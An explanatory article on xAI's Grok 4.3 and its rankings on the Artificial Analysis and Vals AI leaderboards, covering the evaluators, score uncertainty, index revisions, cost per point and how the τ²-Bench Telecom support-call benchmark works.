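# Grok 4.3 on the Artificial Analysis and Vals AI leaderboards

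## What xAI claimed, and who runs the two leaderboards

Grok 4.3 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI opened it to software developers on 30 April 2026 and soon afterwards announced that it ranked first on several leaderboards. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run the leaderboards that xAI cited. Both keep adding new models and replacing old tests, so any claim of first place needs a date.

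The release date comes from Artificial Analysis's *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). Oracle offered the model on its cloud service from 1 May. According to Oracle's release note, *Use xAI Grok 4.3 in OCI Generative AI* (2026), Grok 4.3 matches its predecessor, Grok 4.20, in scale, and has an improved architecture and a knowledge cutoff of December 2025. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is one million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1,500 A4 pages by the estimate in Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.3*. Grok 4.3 cost much less to use than Grok 4.20. It scored 53 overall on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, below the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

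Developers can also choose the model's reasoning effort, meaning how much it thinks before it answers. The Tech Outlook's launch article, *Grok 4.3 now live on the xAI API*, described reasoning as always on, with low, medium and high levels. By June xAI was also listing "none", for simple requests where speed matters most. Artificial Analysis scores each setting as a separate entry, so a rank for "Grok 4.3" applies to only one level of effort, usually high. In September 2026, the changelog on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* showed six entries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

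On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that xAI would merge with his rocket company SpaceX (Bloomberg, *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026), and both leaderboards now use the new name for the same company. Grok 4.5, a successor to Grok 4.3, followed two days after the renaming (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

### The claims

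xAI made its first ranking claims in early May, in a post on Musk's social network X. Sulat, a directory of AI models that reproduces xAI's posts, preserves the wording. Grok 4.3, xAI wrote, topped the Artificial Analysis leaderboards in agentic tool calling and in instruction following, and "ranks #1 in @ValsAI enterprise domains like case law and corporate finance".

The passage contains four claims. In agentic tool calling, a model makes a series of structured requests that outside software carries out, such as looking up a customer's account, and each request depends on the result of the previous one. Instruction following means keeping to the conditions the user set. The other two claims concern questions about court decisions and about companies' financial documents. xAI named no test in the passage and gave no scores, and the word "like" leaves it unclear whether the company meant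 to include other Vals AI domains.

Six weeks later, Amazon had begun to offer Grok 4.3 through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), dated 15 June, recommended the model for case law research and financial documents but mentioned no ranks. Two days later, xAI's *Grok on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) repeated the ranks, this time naming their sources.

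| Subject | Post on X, early May | Bedrock announcement, 17 June | Footnote in June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tool calling | First at Artificial Analysis | First on Tau2 Telecom | Yes |
| Instruction following | First at Artificial Analysis | No claim | – |
| Hallucination | Not among the four claims | First on Omniscience, with the lowest rate among frontier models | Yes |
| Case law | First at Vals AI | First on Case Law | No |
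| Corporate finance | First at Vals AI | First on Corporate Finance | No |

Hallucination is a model's tendency to state false things as fact. Before June, The Tech Outlook had already relayed a claim that Grok 4.3 had the lowest hallucination rate on the market. The June claim added the name of a test. Instruction following was no longer on the list of first places, and xAI did not explain why.

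xAI put an asterisk on both of its Artificial Analysis claims, and the footnote reads "In comparison to major frontier labs". "Frontier lab" is a loose term for a company that builds the most capable models. It nearly always covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but usage varies beyond those three, and xAI did not list the labs it had in mind. Taken literally, the two claims mean that Grok 4.3 beat the models of a group that xAI chose, and they would still be true if a model from a company outside the group had scored higher. The Vals AI claims have no asterisk and cover the whole leaderboard, which makes them bolder and easier to check.

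### Artificial Analysis and Vals AI

Artificial Analysis began as a side project. In an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), founders George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith said that Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant in 2023 and kept needing to know which model was good enough for each step, but found almost nobody comparing models independently. The site went public in January 2024, and two years later the firm had just over 20 people.

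Artificial Analysis has run the tests itself from the start, instead of collecting developers' published scores, and it puts the questions to all models in the same way. Developers prompt their models differently, which can change the ranking when models are only a few points apart. Hill-Smith said, for example, that Google gave its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model 32 worked examples in every topic to get a score above GPT-4's on a well-known knowledge test.

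Artificial Analysis' public website is free. Its founders said that businesses choosing AI products pay the firm for reports and data, and companies that build AI pay it for private benchmarking of their own products. *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists the smaller plan for reports and data at $417 a month per seat. The firm also raised a seed round through AI Grant, the start-up programme of the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

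Some of Artificial Analysis's paying customers are therefore in the industry it ranks. Its stated policy is that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. A developer that gives the testers private access before release could also give them a better model than the public will get, so Artificial Analysis registers accounts that do not carry its name and repeats the tests through them. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals cannot cheat either.

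Vals AI, founded in San Francisco in 2024, tests models on professional work in law, finance, medicine and coding. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* states that the firm runs all its own evaluations and creates many of the benchmarks in-house. *Vals AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, says the company negotiates contracts with large enterprises and the labs that make the models, which pay for platform access and the volume of testing they do. The public leaderboards bring in little revenue directly. In Sacra's account, they build the trust that makes buyers willing to pay for private tests.

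Investors put $5 million into Vals AI in 2024 and another $40 million in August 2026, at a valuation of $400 million. In *Series A*, chief executive Krishnan (2026) announced the second round and reported that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. He also said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had cited Vals AI's results in their model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models.

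Vals AI calls itself "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence", and *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, by its backer 8VC, points out that it has no model of its own to sell. That counts in its favor, but such a firm can still have an interest in keeping model makers as customers. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written for the lead investor Andreessen Horowitz, compares the firm to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. Perhaps unintentionally, the comparison also illustrates this conflict of interest, since bond issuers pay those agencies for their ratings. Many critics blamed that arrangement for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. None of this is evidence that Vals AI or Artificial Analysis has bent a result for xAI or anyone else, but it is a reason to care about how they protect their tests.

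### What a score can and cannot show

The main protection is keeping the test questions secret. If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. To prevent this, Vals AI divides most of its benchmarks into three parts: a public validation set that shows what the questions are like, a larger private validation set that companies can license and run themselves, and a test set that Vals AI keeps to itself and uses for the published scores. Outsiders therefore have to take those scores largely on trust.

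Developers can aim at a test without cheating, even when the test is secret. Hill-Smith made this point about his own leaderboard. Once everyone watches a benchmark, labs work on the skill it measures, and scores on it can rise faster than general ability does.

Software can grade numerical and multiple-choice answers, but an essay on a court ruling has to be read. With dozens of models to test, testers often use another language model, called a judge model, to grade such answers. Vals AI gives its judge models a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Artificial Analysis used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade one of its tests of office work and reported no sign that Gemini favoured its own answers. Judge models still make mistakes, which affect the scores.

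Then there is plain chance. A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection of equally good ones would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that accident. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked simply right or wrong, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions:

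standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points either way. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 2 points.

When two models answer the same questions, a paired comparison can measure the gap between them more precisely than treating their scores as separate measurements. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 and another gets 72. Both scores are uncertain, so if they are treated separately, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 6, too large to show which model is better. A paired comparison uses the fact that questions both models got right or both got wrong do nothing to separate them. If the first model got everything right that the second did, plus eight more, the standard error falls to under 3 points and the lead looks real.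 If instead the first model alone was right on 18 questions and the second alone on 10, the gap is still 8 points, but its standard error is about 5 and the lead could easily be luck. Pairing helps whenever two models tend to find the same questions hard, which Miller expects to be the normal case, even for unrelated models.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant by the usual test. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing requires question-by-question results, but a leaderboard normally shows only one total per model. For readers who have only the totals, Wang offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of the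 gap is about as large as the standard error of a single score, which held across many benchmarks. In the example of 80% on 100 questions, that standard error is 4 points, so a lead of less than about 8 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Published error bars also do not all measure the same thing. For a benchmark that it runs once, Vals AI follows Miller and computes the error over the questions. For its case law test, it runs the whole benchmark several times and computes the error from how much the totals differ between runs. This second method estimates how much the score would change if the same model answered the same questions again. It leaves out the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test, which is why Wang warns against relying on the spread between runs. Artificial Analysis also uses repeated runs to get its margin of at most one point either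 way for the Intelligence Index. Understated errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems reachable. Its saturation index divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. To stop very large tests from dominating, the standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. On a 400-question test where the first model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%, the index is 0.96, well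 inside the paper's "very high" band. If the fifth model scored 70%, the index would be 0.07.

Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that reviews the study, notes that this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test set private made little difference, but that finding is weak because only four of the 60 were private.

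According to Li and colleagues, Vals AI replaced its corporate finance test, CorpFin, in May 2026 because the test no longer separated the models well enough. xAI was still advertising first place in corporate finance on 17 June.

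## The score of 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

xAI claimed first place only in particular subjects. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall measure, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of several benchmarks. Grok 4.3 scored 53 on it at launch and came eighth. By July its score was 38. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the meantime, and it kept changing them: the firm issued eight revisions of the index between June and November 2026. A score on one version therefore says little about a score on another, even when the numbers look alike.

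### How version 4.0 worked

The score of 53 is from version 4.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. This version had ten tests in four categories. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each category made up a quarter of the total score.

| Category (25% each) | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets like those of professionals in 44 occupations |
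| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer with a phone or mobile data problem |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete 44 computing tasks by typing commands |
| Coding | SciCode | Write code for scientific problems |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many disciplines |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
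| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve 71 unpublished research problems in physics |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 6,000 factual questions, or decline when unsure |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason about the contents of long documents |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |

Artificial Analysis added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt to the index in January. They replaced tests that the best models had largely mastered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On CritPt, its score was below 12%, the highest of any model. The change lowered the top score on the index from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported, although no model had become worse.

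Artificial Analysis calculates the index as a weighted average of test results, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the tests produce a percentage, but GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis has to convert to that scale. Elo ratings are computed from pairwise comparisons, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. For AA-Briefcase, an Elo-rated test added later, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so that a rating of 1,500 counts as 50 out of 100. Elo ratings also drift as new competitors join. The firm therefore freezes each model's rating when it evaluates the model, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

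With ten tests in the average, a good result on one of them moves the total very little. AA-Omniscience shows this well because it enters the index as two components, each with a weight of 6.25% by VentureBeat's account. One is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. The other is the non-hallucination rate, which falls when a model gives wrong answers to questions it could have declined. In its launch report, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.3 had gained 8 points on accuracy over its predecessor, Grok 4.20, and lost 8 points on non-hallucination. The effect on the index was:

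accuracy: +8 × 0.0625 = +0.5

non-hallucination: −8 × 0.0625 = −0.5

The two changes cancelled each other out. Even without the loss, Grok 4.3 would have needed a 16-point gain in accuracy to raise its total by one point.

Its total nevertheless rose by 4 points, so most of the improvement came from other tests. The largest gain was on GDPval-AA, where its rating rose by 321. If Artificial Analysis was already converting ratings to scores as it now does for AA-Briefcase, that gain raised its GDPval-AA score by 16 points. In version 4.1 of the index, the Agents category had a weight of 34%, and GDPval-AA accounted for 20 percentage points of that. If GDPval-AA had the same share of the category's 25% weight in version 4.0, the gain would have added about 2.4 points to the index, more than half of the increase.

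### Eighth place, at a tenth of the cost

The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts* reports the launch standings and what Artificial Analysis paid to run the ten tests on three of the models. The figures for Grok 4.20 follow from Artificial Analysis's statement that Grok 4.3 scored 4 points more than Grok 4.20 and was about 20% cheaper to test.

| Model | Score on v4.0 | Cost to run the index | Points per dollar |
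|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60 | $3,959 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 57 | $4,811 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 57 | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 53 | $395 | 0.134 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 49 | about $490 | about 0.1 |

Grok 4.3 scored just above Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each score has a margin of error of up to one point either way, so the order of these three models may be due to chance. That margin is too small to explain Grok 4.3's 4-point gain over Grok 4.20 or its 7-point deficit to GPT-5.5.

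Grok 4.3's rank depends on whether multiple entries for the same model are counted separately. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the leaderboard dated 31 May, lists ten entries with 54 points or more, which would put Grok 4.3 eleventh at best. Three of the ten are GPT-5.5 at different levels of reasoning effort, and two are Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.8 had by then taken first place with 61.

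Testing Grok 4.3 cost a tenth as much as testing GPT-5.5 and a twelfth as much as testing Claude Opus 4.7. It also cost a quarter of the $1,574 that Artificial Analysis spent in January testing Grok 4, an older xAI model.

A price cut partly explains this. Developers pay separately for input tokens, the text a model reads, and output tokens, the text it writes, including its reasoning. xAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Grok 4.3. Those prices were 37.5% and 58.3% lower than Grok 4.20's, which work out to $2 and $6.

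The total bill fell by much less because Grok 4.3 used more tokens. It generated about 44% more output tokens on the same tests. At the lower price, that output cost 40% less than before (0.417 × 1.44 = 0.60), but the total bill fell by only about 20%. Grok 4.3 must therefore have used more input tokens too, at least 28% more if Artificial Analysis paid only the two list prices. That would fit Grok 4.3 taking more steps in agentic tasks, since each step usually resends the whole task history. A customer who moved from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3 on similar work should have expected a saving closer to 20% than to 58%.

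Grok 4.3 was also fast. In June, Artificial Analysis found that it spent 1.5 minutes writing per task at high effort, compared with 3.7 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had scored about the same as Grok 4.3 on version 4.0.

### The Pareto frontier and "intelligence per dollar"

Artificial Analysis described Grok 4.3 at launch as "sitting comfortably on the Pareto frontier for intelligence versus cost". A model is on this frontier if no other model is at least as good on both score and cost and strictly better on one of them. Claude Opus 4.7 was off the frontier in April because GPT-5.5 scored 3 points more and cost $852 less to test. Grok 4.3 was on it because every model with a higher score cost more, and every cheaper model scored lower.

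A place on the frontier recommends a model to buyers with limited budgets, but the model may still score badly, because the cheapest model is always on the frontier. A model can also lose its place quickly. In June the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 44 on the next version of the index at a cost of $0.04 per task. Artificial Analysis later listed Grok 4.3 at 38 points and $0.15 per task. The firm changed how it averages costs in between, so the two amounts are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough that DeepSeek's model was almost certainly both cheaper and better. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis found only models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI on the frontier, and none from xAI.

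xAI itself advertised 2 to 10 times more "intelligence per dollar". One way to check this is to divide each launch score by the cost of running the index, as in the last column of the table above. Grok 4.3 comes out about 9 times better than GPT-5.5 and 11 times better than Claude Opus 4.7. Compared with Grok 4.20 it is only about 1.35 times better. The arithmetic therefore roughly supports the upper end of xAI's range against the two expensive flagships, and does not support even the lower end against xAI's own previous model.

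Dividing Intelligence Index points by dollars is misleading because the index, like the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero. A score twice as high doesn't mean twice as much intelligence, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A score of zero means only that a model failed every task in a particular selection and got the minimum for its Elo rating. If the selection included easier tests, every model would have some points to start with.

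Grok 4.3's advantage in points per dollar depends on where the index sets its zero. If Artificial Analysis had set it 40 points higher, GPT-5.5 would have 20 points and Grok 4.3 would have 13. They would still be 7 points apart, but Grok 4.3's advantage per dollar would shrink from about 9 times to 6.5. Changing the tests has a similar effect. On version 4.1 of the index, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Grok 4.3 scored 38. Dividing those scores by the same costs would give Grok 4.3 an advantage of 6.9 times.

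Such ratios also favour cheap, weak models. A model that scored 5 points and cost $10 to test would earn 0.5 points per dollar, nearly four times as many as Grok 4.3, but would be useless for most work. It makes more sense to choose the cheapest model that scores high enough for the user's needs. By that method, Grok 4.3 was an excellent choice in April for anyone satisfied with 53 points, but it scored too low for anyone who needed 57.

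### From 53 to 38

On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 of the index, which gave more weight to agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions instead of giving one answer. The Agents category rose from 25% to 34% of the total, and General fell from 25% to 18%. GDPval-AA became the test with the largest weight, at 20%. Its new edition let models take up to 250 turns per task instead of 100 and used three judge models instead of one.

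Artificial Analysis removed two of Grok 4.3's best tests from the index at the same time. It dropped IFBench because the test was saturated, and it replaced τ²-Bench Telecom with τ³-Bench Banking, a harder set of customer-service tasks from the same family. The instruction-following and tool-calling ranks that xAI had announced in May came from the two removed tests. On 17 June, a day after the change, xAI advertised first place on τ²-Bench Telecom in its Bedrock announcement.

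Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs Grok 4.3* lists Grok 4.3's score as 38 at high reasoning effort, 37 at medium, 36 at low and 25 with reasoning switched off. These scores are from version 4.1.1 of the index, a small August revision, but the score at high effort was already 38 in early July.

The 15-point drop could have happened either because the index became harder for all models or because it no longer includes the material on which Grok 4.3 did unusually well. The scores of other models that Artificial Analysis tested on both versions help distinguish these causes.

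| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 38 | −15 |

Every model's score fell, so some of the drop has nothing to do with Grok. The two leaders lost only 5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.6, whose scores had been much closer to Grok 4.3's in April, lost 11. Grok 4.3 lost 15. Each score has a margin of error of about a point, so the 4-point difference is probably real, though not enormous.

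The removal of the tests on which Grok scored best can account for only a little of the extra loss. Removing a test changes the gap between two models by the difference in their scores on it, multiplied by its weight. A 10-point lead on a test with a weight of 10% adds one point to the gap on the index. Grok 4.3 cannot have had a large lead over the other top models on IFBench, since Artificial Analysis dropped the test because it failed to separate them. On τ²-Bench Telecom, Grok's 98% was level with the score of GLM-5.1, a model from Z.AI. Near-perfect scores on such tests had raised the index scores of all the strong models by similar amounts.

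The tests that replaced them or gained weight hurt Grok 4.3 more. Its deficit to GPT-5.5 grew from 7 points to 17. The new banking test could explain at most 4.3 of those 17 points, because GPT-5.5 scored 31% on it and the test had a weight of 14%, so the difference would be 31 × 0.14 = 4.3 points even if Grok 4.3 had scored zero. At least 12 points must therefore come from the other eight tests. They included the new GDPval-AA and a new edition of Terminal-Bench, with higher turn limits, which together made up 36% of the index. Grok 4.3 had looked closer to the leaders in April partly because a good share of the old index consisted of tasks that all of them could do.

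The revision also changed Grok 4.3's standing against open-weight models, whose developers publish them for others to download and run. In April, Grok 4.3 was one point behind Kimi K2.6. In June, it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 (both 44), Kimi K2.6 (43) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (42).

Grok 4.3 scored only 2 points lower at low effort than at high effort, but turning reasoning off lowered its score by another 11 points. Anyone paying for the model can therefore get most of the benefit of reasoning at low effort. The setting makes a much larger difference for newer models. On version 5 of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much.

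### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI made up the lost ground with its next two models. On 8 July, as Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reported, Grok 4.5 scored 54 on version 4.1, behind Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. At first sight that is one point more than Grok 4.3's launch score. On the same version of the index the improvement was 16 points.

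Grok 4.5 was much larger than Grok 4.3. Elon Musk said it had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. If he meant Grok 4.3, that model would have about 500 billion, though xAI has not published a figure. Smaller models are generally cheaper to run, which may be one reason xAI could sell Grok 4.3 for so little. Grok 4.5 cost more, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the same as Grok 4.20 before its price cut. Its context window was 500,000 tokens, half as long as Grok 4.3's.

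In early August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, which uses a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade answers on three of the tests. It also updated the tasks and grading of τ³-Bench Banking. Most scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points, for a version of Muse Spark. These changes were small compared with those in June, but the largest still exceeded the index's stated margin of error.

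On 12 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on that version of the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. The firm reported a gain of 5 points over Grok 4.5 and 23 over Grok 4.3. In a little over three months, xAI had narrowed its gap to the leader from 7 points to 2, on a harder set of tests.

Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.3 at $0.15 per task on the index, while Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 and Grok 4.6 cost $0.84. xAI kept the price per token the same between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, apart from a higher charge for input that a customer sends repeatedly, so most of the increase between those two came from the newer model using more tokens. Grok 4.3 remained the cheap option in xAI's range, but its price was no longer competitive for its score.

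### Versions 4.2 to 5

Artificial Analysis had planned to make its next major changes to the index all at once, in version 5. In September it began introducing them early. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several big launches, but that models were now improving too quickly to wait (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Version | Launched in 2026 | Highest score at launch | Weight of private tests |
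|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | 60, Claude Fable 5 | 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Claude Fable 5.1, score not in the announcement | 40% |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 53, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 45% |
| 5.0 | 27 October | 58, Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% |

Private tests are tests whose questions or answers Artificial Analysis or its partners keep secret. Artificial Analysis said it gave them more weight "to prevent gaming", meaning attempts by a lab to raise its score on a test without making its model more capable in general. It did not accuse xAI or any other lab of doing this.

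Saturation was the other main reason for the changes. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis called an exceptional test but said models had now mastered. It added AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects lasting several weeks, and GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only if they meet every criterion.

Version 4.3 followed three days later, according to Artificial Analysis's changelog. It introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced τ³-Bench Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a broader range of office work across many business applications. τ³-Bench Banking had itself replaced τ²-Bench Telecom in June, less than three months earlier. The highest score on the banking test was 33% in early July, and by mid-August Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had reached 51%, partly because of corrections to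 the grading.

Artificial Analysis announced that the top score on version 4.3 of the index was 53, shared by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.3 had placed eighth with the same score in April, although the two new models were far more capable than anything available then. Older models' scores fell because the index had become harder. Claude Opus 5 went from 63 on version 4.1.1 to 51 on version 4.3, Claude Fable 5 from 62 to 50, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 61 to 47.

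Weaker models fell further. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which had been 4 points ahead of Grok 4.3 in the summer, fell from 42 on version 4.1 of the index to 26 on version 4.3. A similar drop would put Grok 4.3 in the twenties, but this is only an estimate from one comparable model.

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October. The new version has nine tests in four equally weighted categories, now named Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General. It drops GDPval-AA, the source of Grok 4.3's biggest improvement in April, along with SciCode and AA-LCR, and replaces AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam with revised editions. None of the ten tests behind the score of 53 remains in its original form.

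CritPt results show why Artificial Analysis felt it had to keep updating the index. In January the best model solved under 12% of the benchmark's physics problems. When a second edition came out later in the year, seven models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis left those 30 out of the index. Even on the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. The newer models have somewhat of an advantage in this comparison because the second edition lets them run code while they work.

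The newest Grok models ranked lower in these versions. The six highest scores that Artificial Analysis announced for version 4.3 of the index ranged from 53 to 47, and none belonged to a Grok model. On version 5, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Grok 4.6 could have scored at most 50.

Artificial Analysis has not published a version 5 score for Grok 4.3 or most other older models. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, matched 87 models from a gallery of language-model designs to their Artificial Analysis pages, and only 15 had a version 5 total on 2 November. Raschka keeps scores from the previous version in a separate field because a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as the models. The website Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of AI progress because version 5 covered only the newest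 models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers. Results from models that took both an old test and a new one link the two tests, so models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale. Artificial Analysis says this allows comparisons between models released years apart.

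Artificial Analysis's page for Grok 4.3 now shows a dash instead of an Intelligence Index score. The page labels the model "deprecated" and suggests Grok 4.6 instead. Despite the label, three providers still offer Grok 4.3. xAI still charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, well below the medians of $2 and $10 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis also still measures the model's speed, but every 18 hours instead of every 6.

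## Agentic tool calling: τ²-Bench Telecom and GDPval-AA

xAI based its claim to lead in agentic tool calling on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test in which the model works as a support agent for a phone company. Grok 4.3 scored 98% on it at launch. A much smaller model had already scored higher, and so many models were close to 100% that two or three failed conversations could change their order. GDPval-AA, a test of longer office work, says more about Grok 4.3. There it improved far more, but it stayed well behind the leading models.

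### How τ²-Bench Telecom works

Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for customer service, published *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). An earlier test, τ-bench, simulated the help desks of an airline and an online shop, with one language model as the agent and another as a customer who could only talk. *τ²-Bench* added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the repair work themselves.

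The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can check and change the phone's settings. Because the customer does not know what is wrong, the agent has to find the fault by asking questions and then talk the customer through the repair. Barres and colleagues call this arrangement dual control.

The τ²-Bench paper formally describes the test as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Two players act in a shared world, and each observes only part of it. On each turn, one player either calls a tool or sends the other a message. The world's state consists of the company's database, the phone's settings and a log of everything that has happened. A reward function turns that state into a score between 0 and 1.

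The phone company has only five plans, nine lines and four customers. The agent has 13 tools, seven for reading information and six for changing it. The customer has 30, half for reading information and half for changing settings. The customer may act only when the agent asks for something, and the phone's tools return only what a person could read on the screen.

τ²-Bench Telecom builds its tasks from 15 groups of faults. Each fault has functions that create it, repair it and check the repair. For a phone stuck in airplane mode, for example, the functions switch the mode on, switch it off and check that the phone has service. A program combines faults, taking at most one from each group, to produce 2,285 tasks. It then confirms that the known repairs solve each task and that the task remains unsolved until all of them are complete.

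From these, Barres and colleagues chose 114 tasks for the standard test. In 29 the customer has no service, in 36 mobile data does not work, and in 49 the customer cannot send picture messages. Each task combines two to nine faults. The picture-message tasks are the hardest because other faults, such as a missing connection, often have to be fixed first. They take six repair steps on average and up to 12.

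The simulated customers also differ in how easy they are to help. One persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows the common settings and listens patiently. Another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions, and does not know what a VPN is. In the remaining tasks, the customer has no persona.

### One support call

Suppose a customer's mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode and the company has not enabled roaming on the line. Both faults appear in the paper's examples. A call about them could go as follows.

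1. The test software switches on airplane mode on the simulated phone and switches off roaming in the company's records.
2. The customer writes that mobile data does not work. The customer's instructions describe the problem but not its causes.
3. The agent looks up the customer's account and asks what the phone's status bar shows.
4. The customer calls a tool that reads the status bar, and reports that airplane mode is on.
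5. The agent asks the customer to turn it off. The customer calls the tool for that, and the phone's settings change.
6. Mobile data still does not work. The agent finds that the line has no roaming and enables it with one of its own tools.
7. The customer tries again and reports that the data works.
8. The test software checks the final state of the phone and the account.

In the telecom tasks, the score depends only on whether the phone works at the end, not on how politely, clearly or skilfully the agent handled the problem. There is no partial credit, so an agent that repairs five out of six faults gets zero, the same as one that repairs none.

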